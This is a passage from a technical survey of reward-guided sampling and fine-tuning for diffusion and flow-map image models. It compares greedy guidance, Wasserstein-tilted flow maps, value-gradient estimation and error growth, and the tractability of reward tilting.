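An older shortcut, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), follows the gradient of the reward at the average endpoint, x + (1 − t)b_t(x), which is also where a single large ODE step from x would land. In the same analysis, Huang and colleagues therefore interpret DPS as FMRG with a very inaccurate flow map.

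Greedy guidance is too strong. The table gives the output variance in the Gaussian example. The second column uses zero base drift, and the third uses the drift that flow matching would learn if the noise and data were both standard Gaussians.

| Method | Zero drift | Flow-matching drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tilting | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimal deterministic control | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Greedy guidance | 0.14 | 0.04 |

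Both base flows map every starting point to itself, so tilting gives the same result for both. Deterministic control gives different results because its penalty depends on the path as well as the outputs. Under flow matching, the samples move closer together until the halfway point and then spread out again, which magnifies a push made at the halfway point by a factor of 1.4. The control can therefore move the outputs further for the same energy.

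Stopping the guidance early can undo the excess. With zero drift, greedy guidance up to t = 0.69 gives the optimal variance of 0.25. On images, stopping at t = 0.25 improved GenEval scores at every computing budget. Guo and colleagues found that the last steps matter most, but they trained on a preference score, which also depends on colour and detail, whereas GenEval scores depend largely on what is settled early in sampling.

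On GenEval, Huang and colleagues used a combination of four preference and prompt-agreement scores to steer a flow map derived from FLUX. The unguided model scored 0.67, while FMRG scored 0.77 with 20 network evaluations and 0.80 with 100. A method that uses many parallel samples to target the tilted distribution also scored 0.77, but needed 1,400 evaluations.

*AegisFlow* (2026) addresses the short-sightedness of greedy guidance. It also steers without training, but derives the control from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman value function. Its objective includes a barrier term that enforces constraints along the path.

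### Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps

FMRG has to compute its pushes again for every sample. Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps (WTF), the method of Mammadov and colleagues, trains the flow map itself to include the optimal control. Their analysis begins with the cost of taking one starting point x to one output y,

c(x, y) = min ½ ∫ |dx_t/dt − b_t(x_t)|² dt,

where the minimum is over all paths from x to y. Following the base flow costs nothing. The penalty for a whole output distribution is the average cost of the cheapest way to produce it from the starting noise.

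Mammadov and colleagues considered using the ordinary Wasserstein distance between the fine-tuned and base outputs. This would give a second map applied after the base model, so generation would take two stages. Their cost instead gives a single flow that starts from the usual noise.

They prove that the problem separates into one problem for each starting point:

y*(x) = the y that maximises r(y) − α c(x, y).

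In the transport problem, the output distribution is unconstrained, so the best destination for each starting point can be found independently. Tilting can't be split into independent problems this way, because the probability it gives an output depends on the rewards of all the others. Tilting also preserves the relative probability of any two outputs with the same reward, whereas transport can change it.

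The per-sample problem specifies where each sample should go, but not the velocity that takes it there. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the transport problem has the same optimal score as the deterministic control problem from the start of this section. Any optimal control also produces an optimal output distribution, so the fine-tuned velocity is b_t + ∇V_t/α.

### Improving a control step by step

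The optimal V_t isn't known at the start of training, but the value of the current control is easier to estimate. Let V^u be the value of following a control u, and let w be any other control. Mammadov and colleagues prove that

V^w_s(x) − V^u_s(x) = (α/2) ∫_s^1 [ |u_t − ∇V^u_t/α|² − |w_t − ∇V^u_t/α|² ] dt,

with everything on the right evaluated along the path of w. Setting w = ∇V^u/α makes the second square zero, so the new control is at least as good as the old one from every state. Repeating this is policy iteration.

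The first round starts from the base model, where V^0_t(x) = r(X_{t,1}(x)), so it gives exactly FMRG's greedy guidance. In the Gaussian example with zero drift, the second round corrects most of the excess.

| Control | Variance of outputs | Average objective, divided by α |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −0.500 |
| After one round | 0.14 | −0.284 |
| After two rounds | 0.24 | −0.250 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | −0.250 |

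### One random draw per value estimate

Evaluating V^u exactly would mean adding up the control energy along the rest of the path. WTF instead picks one random time τ between t and 1, jumps to x_τ and then to x_1, and computes

V̂ = r(x_1) − (α/2)(1 − t)|u_τ(x_τ)|².

Multiplying the energy at one random time by 1 − t gives an unbiased estimate of the integral. The reward term has no sampling error, because the path has only one endpoint. Soft-value estimates from Meta Flow Maps are biased for any finite number of draws. WTF needs no critic either, although its estimate is unbiased only if the two jumps reach the same point as a single jump.

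Each training update has four steps:

1. Draw noise and jump to a random time t with a frozen copy of the current flow map.
2. Jump to τ and then to the finished sample, and compute V̂.
3. Backpropagate through these two jumps to get the gradient of V̂ at x_t.
4. Train the instantaneous velocity at x_t towards b_t + ∇V̂/α, and train longer jumps to agree with the instantaneous velocity.

Mammadov and colleagues found that a simpler method fails. It backpropagates the reward through the jump from noise to output and penalises the change in instantaneous velocity, but the network can avoid the penalty by changing that jump to raise the reward while leaving the instantaneous velocity nearly unchanged.

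If WTF's training reaches a fixed point, the instantaneous velocity is b_t + u*_t, where u* is the optimal control, and the network is the flow map of that velocity. This theorem assumes unlimited samples, so that the average loss is exact, and a network flexible enough to reduce its consistency loss to zero. It doesn't guarantee that training reaches a fixed point.

The theorem also requires smooth rewards and velocities, and the two-point example shows why. Let the reward be 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. The base flow's value jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and its gradient is zero everywhere else, so policy iteration stops immediately with half the samples at +1. But with α = 1, a sample that starts at −0.5 can reach +1 and raise its reward from 0 to 1 using at most 0.14 of control energy. The base velocity changes too sharply near the end of sampling to meet the theorem's conditions.

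### Results on images

For text-to-image generation, Mammadov and colleagues fine-tuned one flow map with HPS v2 as the reward. They gave Adjoint Matching and Flow-GRPO the same starting model and a budget of about 48 GPU-hours each. They measured diversity as the average squared distance between images for the same prompt, using the DreamSim image-similarity model.

| Method | Sampling steps | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Diversity |
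|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.255 | 0.665 | 0.426 |
| Base model | 50 | 0.274 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50 | 0.303 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 50 | 0.357 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| WTF | 1 | 0.347 | 1.069 | 0.325 |
| WTF | 4 | 0.401 | 1.383 | 0.250 |
| WTF | 50 | 0.398 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

At four steps, WTF beat the 50-step baselines on HPS v2 and about matched Adjoint Matching on ImageReward, which none of the methods trained on. Its diversity was 41 per cent below the base model's at four steps and 23 per cent below at 50. Some of the base model's extra diversity at four steps may come from errors in its lower-quality images.

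On ImageNet with one step, WTF scored higher than Variational Flow Maps on HPS v2 (0.319 against 0.307) but lower on ImageReward (0.612 against 0.860) and PickScore. Both had the same diversity, well below the base model's.

WTF reached Adjoint Matching's highest HPS v2 score with 47 times less computation, and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. These ratios don't apply to the models in the table, which all had the same budget. They also exclude the computation needed to make the initial flow map, a step that users with only a velocity model would have to do first. However, the same initial flow map can be reused for many rewards, and the baselines would need a separate distillation after fine-tuning to generate samples in a few steps.

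The large experiments also depart from the theorem. Computing the exact value gradient requires backpropagating the reward's gradient through the flow map, but the image runs apply the gradient at the finished image directly to x_t. In a direct comparison on text-to-image generation, this shortcut raised HPS v2 from 0.377 to 0.395 and diversity from 0.163 to 0.195. The policy-improvement identity doesn't cover the shortcut, because it no longer uses the gradient of the current value. The researchers also rescaled the reward's gradient throughout training to match the size of the base velocity, so α wasn't fixed. The results show that the algorithm works well, but not that it reached the optimum of the transport problem.

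### Tilting compared with transport

Supporters of transport stress that it can reach good outputs that the base model seldom produces. Mammadov and colleagues calculated both optima for a standard Gaussian base and a smooth reward with a peak value of 1, five standard deviations from the centre. The average reward was 0.12 for the base, 0.30 after tilting and 0.55 after transport, with α = 1/7 in both cases. But a higher reward at equal α is not evidence of a better trade-off, because the same α doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. In the earlier Gaussian example, tilting with a third of the original α gives the same distribution as transport.

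The choice of transport distance also affects the optimal outputs, as the table shows for the two-point example with r(x) = (1 + x)/2 and α = 1.

| Penalty | Optimal outputs |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | +1 with probability 0.73, otherwise −1 |
| Half the squared distance that finished samples move | −0.5 and 1.5, equally often |
| Control energy along the base flow | +1 with probability at least 0.90, otherwise −1 |

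Moving finished samples keeps the two groups the same size but takes both away from the data. Controlling the flow with finite energy does the opposite, keeping samples on the data but letting them switch groups. Near t = 1, the base velocity pulls so strongly towards the data that every sample still ends at −1 or +1. Early in sampling, the two groups haven't yet separated, so a small push is enough to switch between them. Switching from a negative start x_0 takes at most x_0²/√π of energy, which makes it worthwhile from any negative start above −1.33. WTF's changes are therefore local along the flow, but not necessarily in the finished images. In Mammadov and colleagues' ImageNet samples, WTF changed composition and colour while keeping the class.

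For images, Huang and colleagues prove a related result. If the data lie on a smooth surface, backpropagating the reward's gradient through the flow map removes the part that points off the surface. WTF's image experiments use a shortcut that loses this protection. In Huang and colleagues' tests, FMRG with the shortcut scored 0.77 on GenEval at 100 evaluations, compared with 0.80 for the full gradient.

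*Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Hwang, Han et al., 2026) uses a Wasserstein penalty only to limit how far each update moves the outputs, and in theory the updates still lead to the tilted distribution. In practice, the method applies the reward weights to samples from the current model rather than the original one. Each round can therefore tilt the distribution again, so the final target no longer corresponds to the original α.

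With a KL penalty, the value function is hard to estimate and rare outputs are hard to reach. The penalty can also move probability between very different kinds of output, as it did when Beyler and Bach rewarded brightness in handwritten digits. The two-point example shows that the definition of transport allows a similar shift.

The strongest reason to keep the KL penalty is that its target is the Bayesian posterior when the reward is a log-likelihood and α = 1. For example, suppose x has a standard Gaussian prior and a measurement of x with Gaussian noise of variance 1 equals zero. The reward is then −x²/2, up to a constant. Tilting gives the correct posterior variance of 1/2, while transport with zero drift gives 1/4, which understates the uncertainty. This matters when the samples should show everything consistent with a measurement, as in medical imaging. If the reward is a preference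 score, there is no correct posterior to reproduce, and the choice between tilting and transport depends on which changes to the base model are acceptable.

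## What the guarantees assume and how errors grow

Five theorems support most of the correspondence between fine-tuning and value functions. They describe ideal samplers, and a few-step sampler violates an assumption of four of them.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Assumption that few steps break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete soft optimality | KL penalty at every step, exact soft values, free choice of each transition | From a fixed starting point, outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution | Free choice, because most samplers can only shift a Gaussian |
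| Memoryless control | Continuous time, exact score and value gradient, outputs independent of the starting noise | Outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution, with or without noise during sampling | Continuous time |
| Noise tilting | Deterministic generator, exact draws from the tilted noise | Outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution | None, although a learned noise model is only approximate |
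| Flow-map consistency | Every jump agrees exactly with one velocity field | Any number of jumps gives the same output | Exact agreement, because long jumps have learned errors |
| Deterministic fixed point | Smooth reward and velocity, exact average loss, a flexible enough network, convergence | The flow map solves the transport problem, which differs from reward tilting | Exact agreement between jumps |

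The first theorem holds for any number of steps. The two-step sampler with states A and B reached the tilted distribution exactly, but only because each step could use any probability distribution.

### How large a step can be

Suppose the base sampler's next state x′ is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The optimal step multiplies this density by exp(V(x′)/α). If V is a straight line with slope g across the region where x′ is likely to land, the product is again Gaussian, with mean μ + σ²g/α and the same variance. If V also bends downwards, with second derivative −c, the variance becomes

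σ²/(1 + σ²c/α).

Shifting the mean is therefore enough only when σ²|c|/α is well below 1. Short steps meet this condition because they add little noise. For the same curvature, if α is ten times smaller, the variance of each step must be ten times smaller too.

A sampler that starts at 0 and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1/K in each of K steps produces standard Gaussian outputs. With r(x)/α = −x²/2, the tilted distribution has variance 0.5. The table shows the output variance of the best sampler that can only shift the mean of each step.

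| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance (target 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

A sampler that can also shrink the noise reaches 0.5 with any number of steps. Shrinking the noise is enough here because the value V is quadratic. When V has several peaks, the distribution of the optimal step can have several peaks too.

If the next state comes from the optimal transition, the average value gradient in *Reward Score Matching* (Lee et al.) gives the exact mean of the optimal step, however long the step is. A long Gaussian step can therefore have the right mean but the wrong spread, like the one-step sampler in the table.

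*GLASS Flows* avoids the problem with a richer transition, an inner ODE that draws the next state without assuming that it is Gaussian. The paper also derives a way to steer this ODE. At each inner point, the sampler combines the outer and inner states into one state at time t* and adds ((1 − t*)²/t*)∇V/α to the predicted endpoint. But steering requires a value gradient at every inner point, so one long step again takes several evaluations. The paper recommends tuning the strength of the guidance, which makes the method inexact. The alternative is a map that already produces the right outputs, such as a generator with tilted noise.

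### Small errors over many steps

Suppose each step makes a particular path 5 per cent more likely than it should be. After 50 steps, the path is 1.05^50 ≈ 11.5 times as likely as it should be. After four steps, the factor is only 1.22. This is the worst case, and the total error is often smaller because errors on different steps and paths cancel.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this growth for language models that use a learned value to choose each token. The paper defines the value as exp(V/α), so at α = 0.1 a 5 per cent error in it corresponds to an error of only about 0.005 in V.

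In the first example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability, and the reward excludes any text that contains c. The correct sampler picks a and b equally often. If the learned value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, the sampler picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 0.512 for ε = 0.05. They prove that the total variation distance from the target grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it levels off. For ε = 0.05, the distance is about 0.02 after four letters and 0.07 after 50. The relative error in the probability of a single text can be much larger. For example, the text of 50 a's is 3.3 times as likely as it should be.

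The second example has a systematic error. The reward is the fraction of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and α = 1/H, so the optimal sampler picks 1 with probability 0.73 each time. The learned value is correct but one step late, so it gives both choices the same score and the sampler reproduces the base model. The error in the value never exceeds a factor of two, yet the KL divergence from the target grows by 0.12 with every step.

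Backtracking helps because a value estimated later can still reveal that the previous choice was bad. The VGB algorithm can delete the last token as well as add a new one. If ẑ(y) is the estimated value of a partial text y, VGB extends y to y′ with weight p(y′|y)ẑ(y′) and returns to the previous text with weight ẑ(y). In the long run, it crosses the link between y and y′ equally often in both directions, in proportion to p(y′)ẑ(y′). A finished text has only one link, and its value exp(r/α) is known exactly. VGB therefore visits finished texts in proportion to p exp(r/α), even if its estimates for unfinished texts are wrong.

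VGB takes longer to run. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, its total running time grows roughly as H³, or H² with a modification. In experiments on the three-letter task with trained values, VGB's advantage over ordinary step-by-step sampling increased with the length of the text. When a language model wrote test cases for Python code, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70. It did slightly worse on the distribution of test-case types, but the difference was within the margin of error.

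The guarantee is hard to apply to a trained critic because regression controls the mean squared error of V, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee useful samples from a bound on that error alone. They do allow a condition weaker than a uniform bound, which limits the average ratio between estimated and true values under the target distribution. VGB then gives most good texts a reasonable probability, but its output may not match the target.

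Errors don't build up in this way if the estimate is self-consistent, meaning it is the exact value function for some other reward. A separate critic need not be self-consistent, but a fine-tuned language model is, because its log ratios with the base model define one reward for each finished text. In a diffusion sampler, those log ratios can give different rewards to two paths that end at the same image, so the argument applies to rewards on paths but not necessarily to rewards on images.

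### Why fewer steps need not be safer

The comparison between 11.5 and 1.22 assumes the same error per step. A four-step sampler would also reach 11.5 if its error per step were 84 per cent. A 50-step sampler makes a new estimate from a less noisy state after every small move, whereas a four-step sampler moves about a quarter of the path on each estimate, including the early ones, when many finished samples are still possible.

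Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, explains why early value gradients are hard to estimate. The gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r(x_1)|x_t] = (t/(1 − t)²) Cov(x_1, r(x_1) | x_t),

where the covariance is over the posterior distribution of endpoints. Common estimates replace this covariance with another one:

- Scoring the average endpoint leaves out the part of the reward that isn't linear across the posterior.
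- A critic trained on dataset images uses the dataset's posterior instead of the generator's.
- Following a single ODE path to its end uses the slope of that path. For standard Gaussian data and a linear reward, the result is too large by a factor of 3.2 at t = 0.25, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 1.05 at t = 0.75.

These errors disappear as the endpoint becomes certain. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, guided steps based on either the average endpoint or a critic raised the HPS v2 score less than half as much at high noise as at low noise. Part of this difference may come from a smaller true gradient, because noisy states differ less in value.

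*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) measured this loss of signal, with the value defined as the probability that the finished image satisfies a condition. For handwritten 3s, the variance of the value across states fell by a factor of 492 from timestep 100 to the noisier timestep 900, and the average size of the guidance fell from 2.32 to 0.23. A critic therefore has to detect much smaller differences early in sampling, when the images are noisiest, than later.

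More steps don't automatically help either: in FewStepRL's tests, average image scores didn't rise systematically beyond four steps.

### Errors in the value and its gradient

Steering uses the gradient of the learned value function, and that gradient can be badly wrong even when the values are accurate. If the true value is V(x) and a critic learns V(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x), its value is never off by more than 0.01, but its gradient can be off by 10.

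Kim's analysis has the same gap. For a critic trained on dataset images, Kim proves that the average error in the value is at most B√(2Δ), where B bounds the size of the reward and Δ is the average KL divergence between the generator's and the dataset's posteriors. Δ never increases as the sample becomes less noisy, but the gradient error contains the factor t/(1 − t)², which rises from 2 at t = 0.5 to 90 at t = 0.9. Kim therefore notes that the gradient error need not fall steadily with the value bound.

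VaLoP predicts one step ahead, evaluates the critic at that less noisy state, and backpropagates the critic's gradient through the step. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised HPS v2 to 0.382, compared with 0.358 when using the critic's gradient at the current state and 0.365 when using the gradient at the later state without backpropagating it. Most of the improvement therefore came from backpropagating through the step, although this comparison used one random seed. VaLoP took 30 seconds per image, compared with 18 for ordinary critic guidance and 15 for a faster version of VaLoP with a small trained network.

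Other methods train for accurate gradients. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits exp(V/α) by least squares with a penalty on its gradient. It proves convergence rates for the function and its gradient, and then for the outputs in Wasserstein distance. If the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, the rates depend on the dimension of that subspace.

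Suchkov (2026), in *WEIRDO*, instead penalises violations of the linear equation Kappen used, which exp(V/α) must satisfy. The exact solution satisfies this equation, so the penalty doesn't bias the answer. Suchkov bounds the error in the guidance with high probability, then uses this to bound the total variation distance between the samplers with estimated and exact guidance. The reward needn't be smooth, but exp(r/α) must be bounded, the data must lie in a bounded region and the base model's score must be available.

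### Bias in approximate guidance

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculate how the bias of value gradients estimated from a few posterior draws changes the outputs. For standard Gaussian data and r(x)/α = −(x − a)²/2, exact tilting gives mean a/2 and variance 0.5. With one draw per step and very small steps, their formulas give mean 0.72a and variance 0.37. The outputs move too far towards the highest-reward point, a, and vary too little, even though the reward is correct and the draws are exact.

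Extra draws can help only slowly when this error is large. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k draws instead of one moves the outputs by at most a constant times √(log k). When the error is small, this limit matters less, and the 1/N rate that Potaptchik and colleagues proved can still apply. For Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, the sampler can make a correction that needs no extra computation by reducing the weight of the reward while the endpoint is uncertain, starting at half the full weight. On real images, users have to tune the assumed variance.

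This correction can't favor the better of two equally likely clusters if the reward is constant within each, because there is still no gradient. Choosing the best of n samples gives the better cluster a share of 1 − 2^(−n). With a reward difference of α, the correct share is 0.73. Choosing from two samples gives 0.75, but choosing from four gives 0.94, so this method can also overshoot.

For guidance based on the average endpoint, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, bound the squared Wasserstein distance between the outputs and the tilted distribution. With G rewards added together, the bound is a sum of three terms, up to a constant:

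- Coupling shift: the target may require different pairs of starting noise and output, while the approximation keeps the base model's pairing.
- Gradient misalignment: G(G − 1)μ² times the average of 1 − cos φ over the path, where μ is the size of each reward's gradient and φ is the angle between gradients.
- Local approximation: G times a quantity that grows with the curvature of exp(r), the number of dimensions and the uncertainty about the endpoint.

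The local term is small near the end of sampling and where the predicted endpoint already has a high reward. The misalignment term is zero for a single reward, but any sum of rewards can be treated as a single reward, so this term partly depends on how one divides the problem. Because its constants are unknown, the bound can't certify a particular sampler. It did lead Yu and colleagues to add a learned correction where the gradients conflict, which raised success on robot manipulation tasks from 9 to 61 per cent.

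*Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (2026) separates the sources of error in a related way for methods that repeatedly select among many parallel samples. Using more samples reduces the finite-sample error, but the errors from the starting distribution, the score network, the step size and the approximate value remain.

### Which rewards are tractable

For some rewards, the exact value gradient is easy to compute. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove that linear rewards need no critic. In the notation used here, if r(x)/α = v·x, then

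∇V_t(x)/α = v/t + s_t(x + (1 − t)²v/t) − s_t(x),

where s_t is the base model's score. Two score evaluations therefore give the exact value gradient. In the two-point example with rewards of 0 and 1 and α = 1, v is 0.5, and the formula gives the correct gradient of 0.81 at x = 0.1 and t = 0.5. With a trained network, the shifted point may lie far from the training data, especially when t is small.

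Even a quadratic reward can make sampling from the tilted distribution intractable. Suppose w_1, …, w_d are whole numbers, and the base model chooses each coordinate of x to be −1 or +1 at random. Let the reward be a large negative multiple of (w·x)², which is highest when the numbers with plus signs and those with minus signs have equal sums. If such a division exists, the tilted distribution puts more than 99 per cent of its weight on solutions, so sampling from it would solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard. So no efficient algorithm can sample from the tilted distribution for every reward of this kind, even approximately, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The proof uses very large coefficients and does not show whether the problem is easier when they are small.

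*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how one measures closeness to the base model. The Wasserstein column uses the squared distance that finished samples move.

| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tractable | Tractable |
| Convex, depends on a few directions | Tractable | Tractable |
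| Concave quadratic, even in one direction | Intractable in general | Tractable |
| Convex quadratic in many directions | Intractable in general | Intractable in general |

With a KL penalty, the algorithm for convex rewards covers the reward with a combination of linear rewards, samples from the corresponding mixture and rejects some samples to correct for the difference. The number of linear pieces can reach (1 + 4LR)^k, where k is the number of directions, L is the reward's maximum steepness and R is the size of the region. For LR = 10, this number grows from 41 when k = 1 to about 10^16 when k = 10.

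With a Wasserstein penalty and a concave reward, the objective for each sample has a single peak, which standard optimisation finds. In the partition example, however, transport is easier because the samples can leave the corners where every coordinate is −1 or +1, so it no longer has to find a valid division of the numbers.

The concave result also doesn't automatically extend to the method of Mammadov and colleagues, because their control energy needn't be a simple function of the destination. We can't use the theorems to determine how hard a typical image reward is either, since neural networks are usually neither convex nor concave and depend on many directions. Moitra and colleagues assume exact scores and leave the effect of score errors largely open.

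### When the reward is wrong

All of these theorems take the reward as given. If the reward for one kind of output is too high by e, exact tilting multiplies the weight of those outputs by an extra factor of exp(e/α). Suppose a flawed kind of image makes up 0.1 per cent of the base model's samples, the true reward is the same for all images, and the reward model scores the flawed ones 0.7 too high. With α = 0.1, the flawed images make up 52 per cent of the tilted distribution, even with a perfect value function and an exact sampler.

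Better estimation can still reduce damage that the reward didn't cause. When Kim steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium towards a higher CLIPScore, the two other scores in the table fell.

| Method | CLIPScore (target) | HPS v2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 28.80 | 0.286 | 5.35 |
| Critic's gradient at the current state | 34.42 | 0.248 | 4.88 |
| VaLoP | 35.98 | 0.266 | 5.00 |

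VaLoP reached a higher CLIPScore and lowered HPS v2 and the aesthetic score by less, but both were still below the unguided model's scores. These two scores are learned from human ratings, so they can miss flaws that people would notice.
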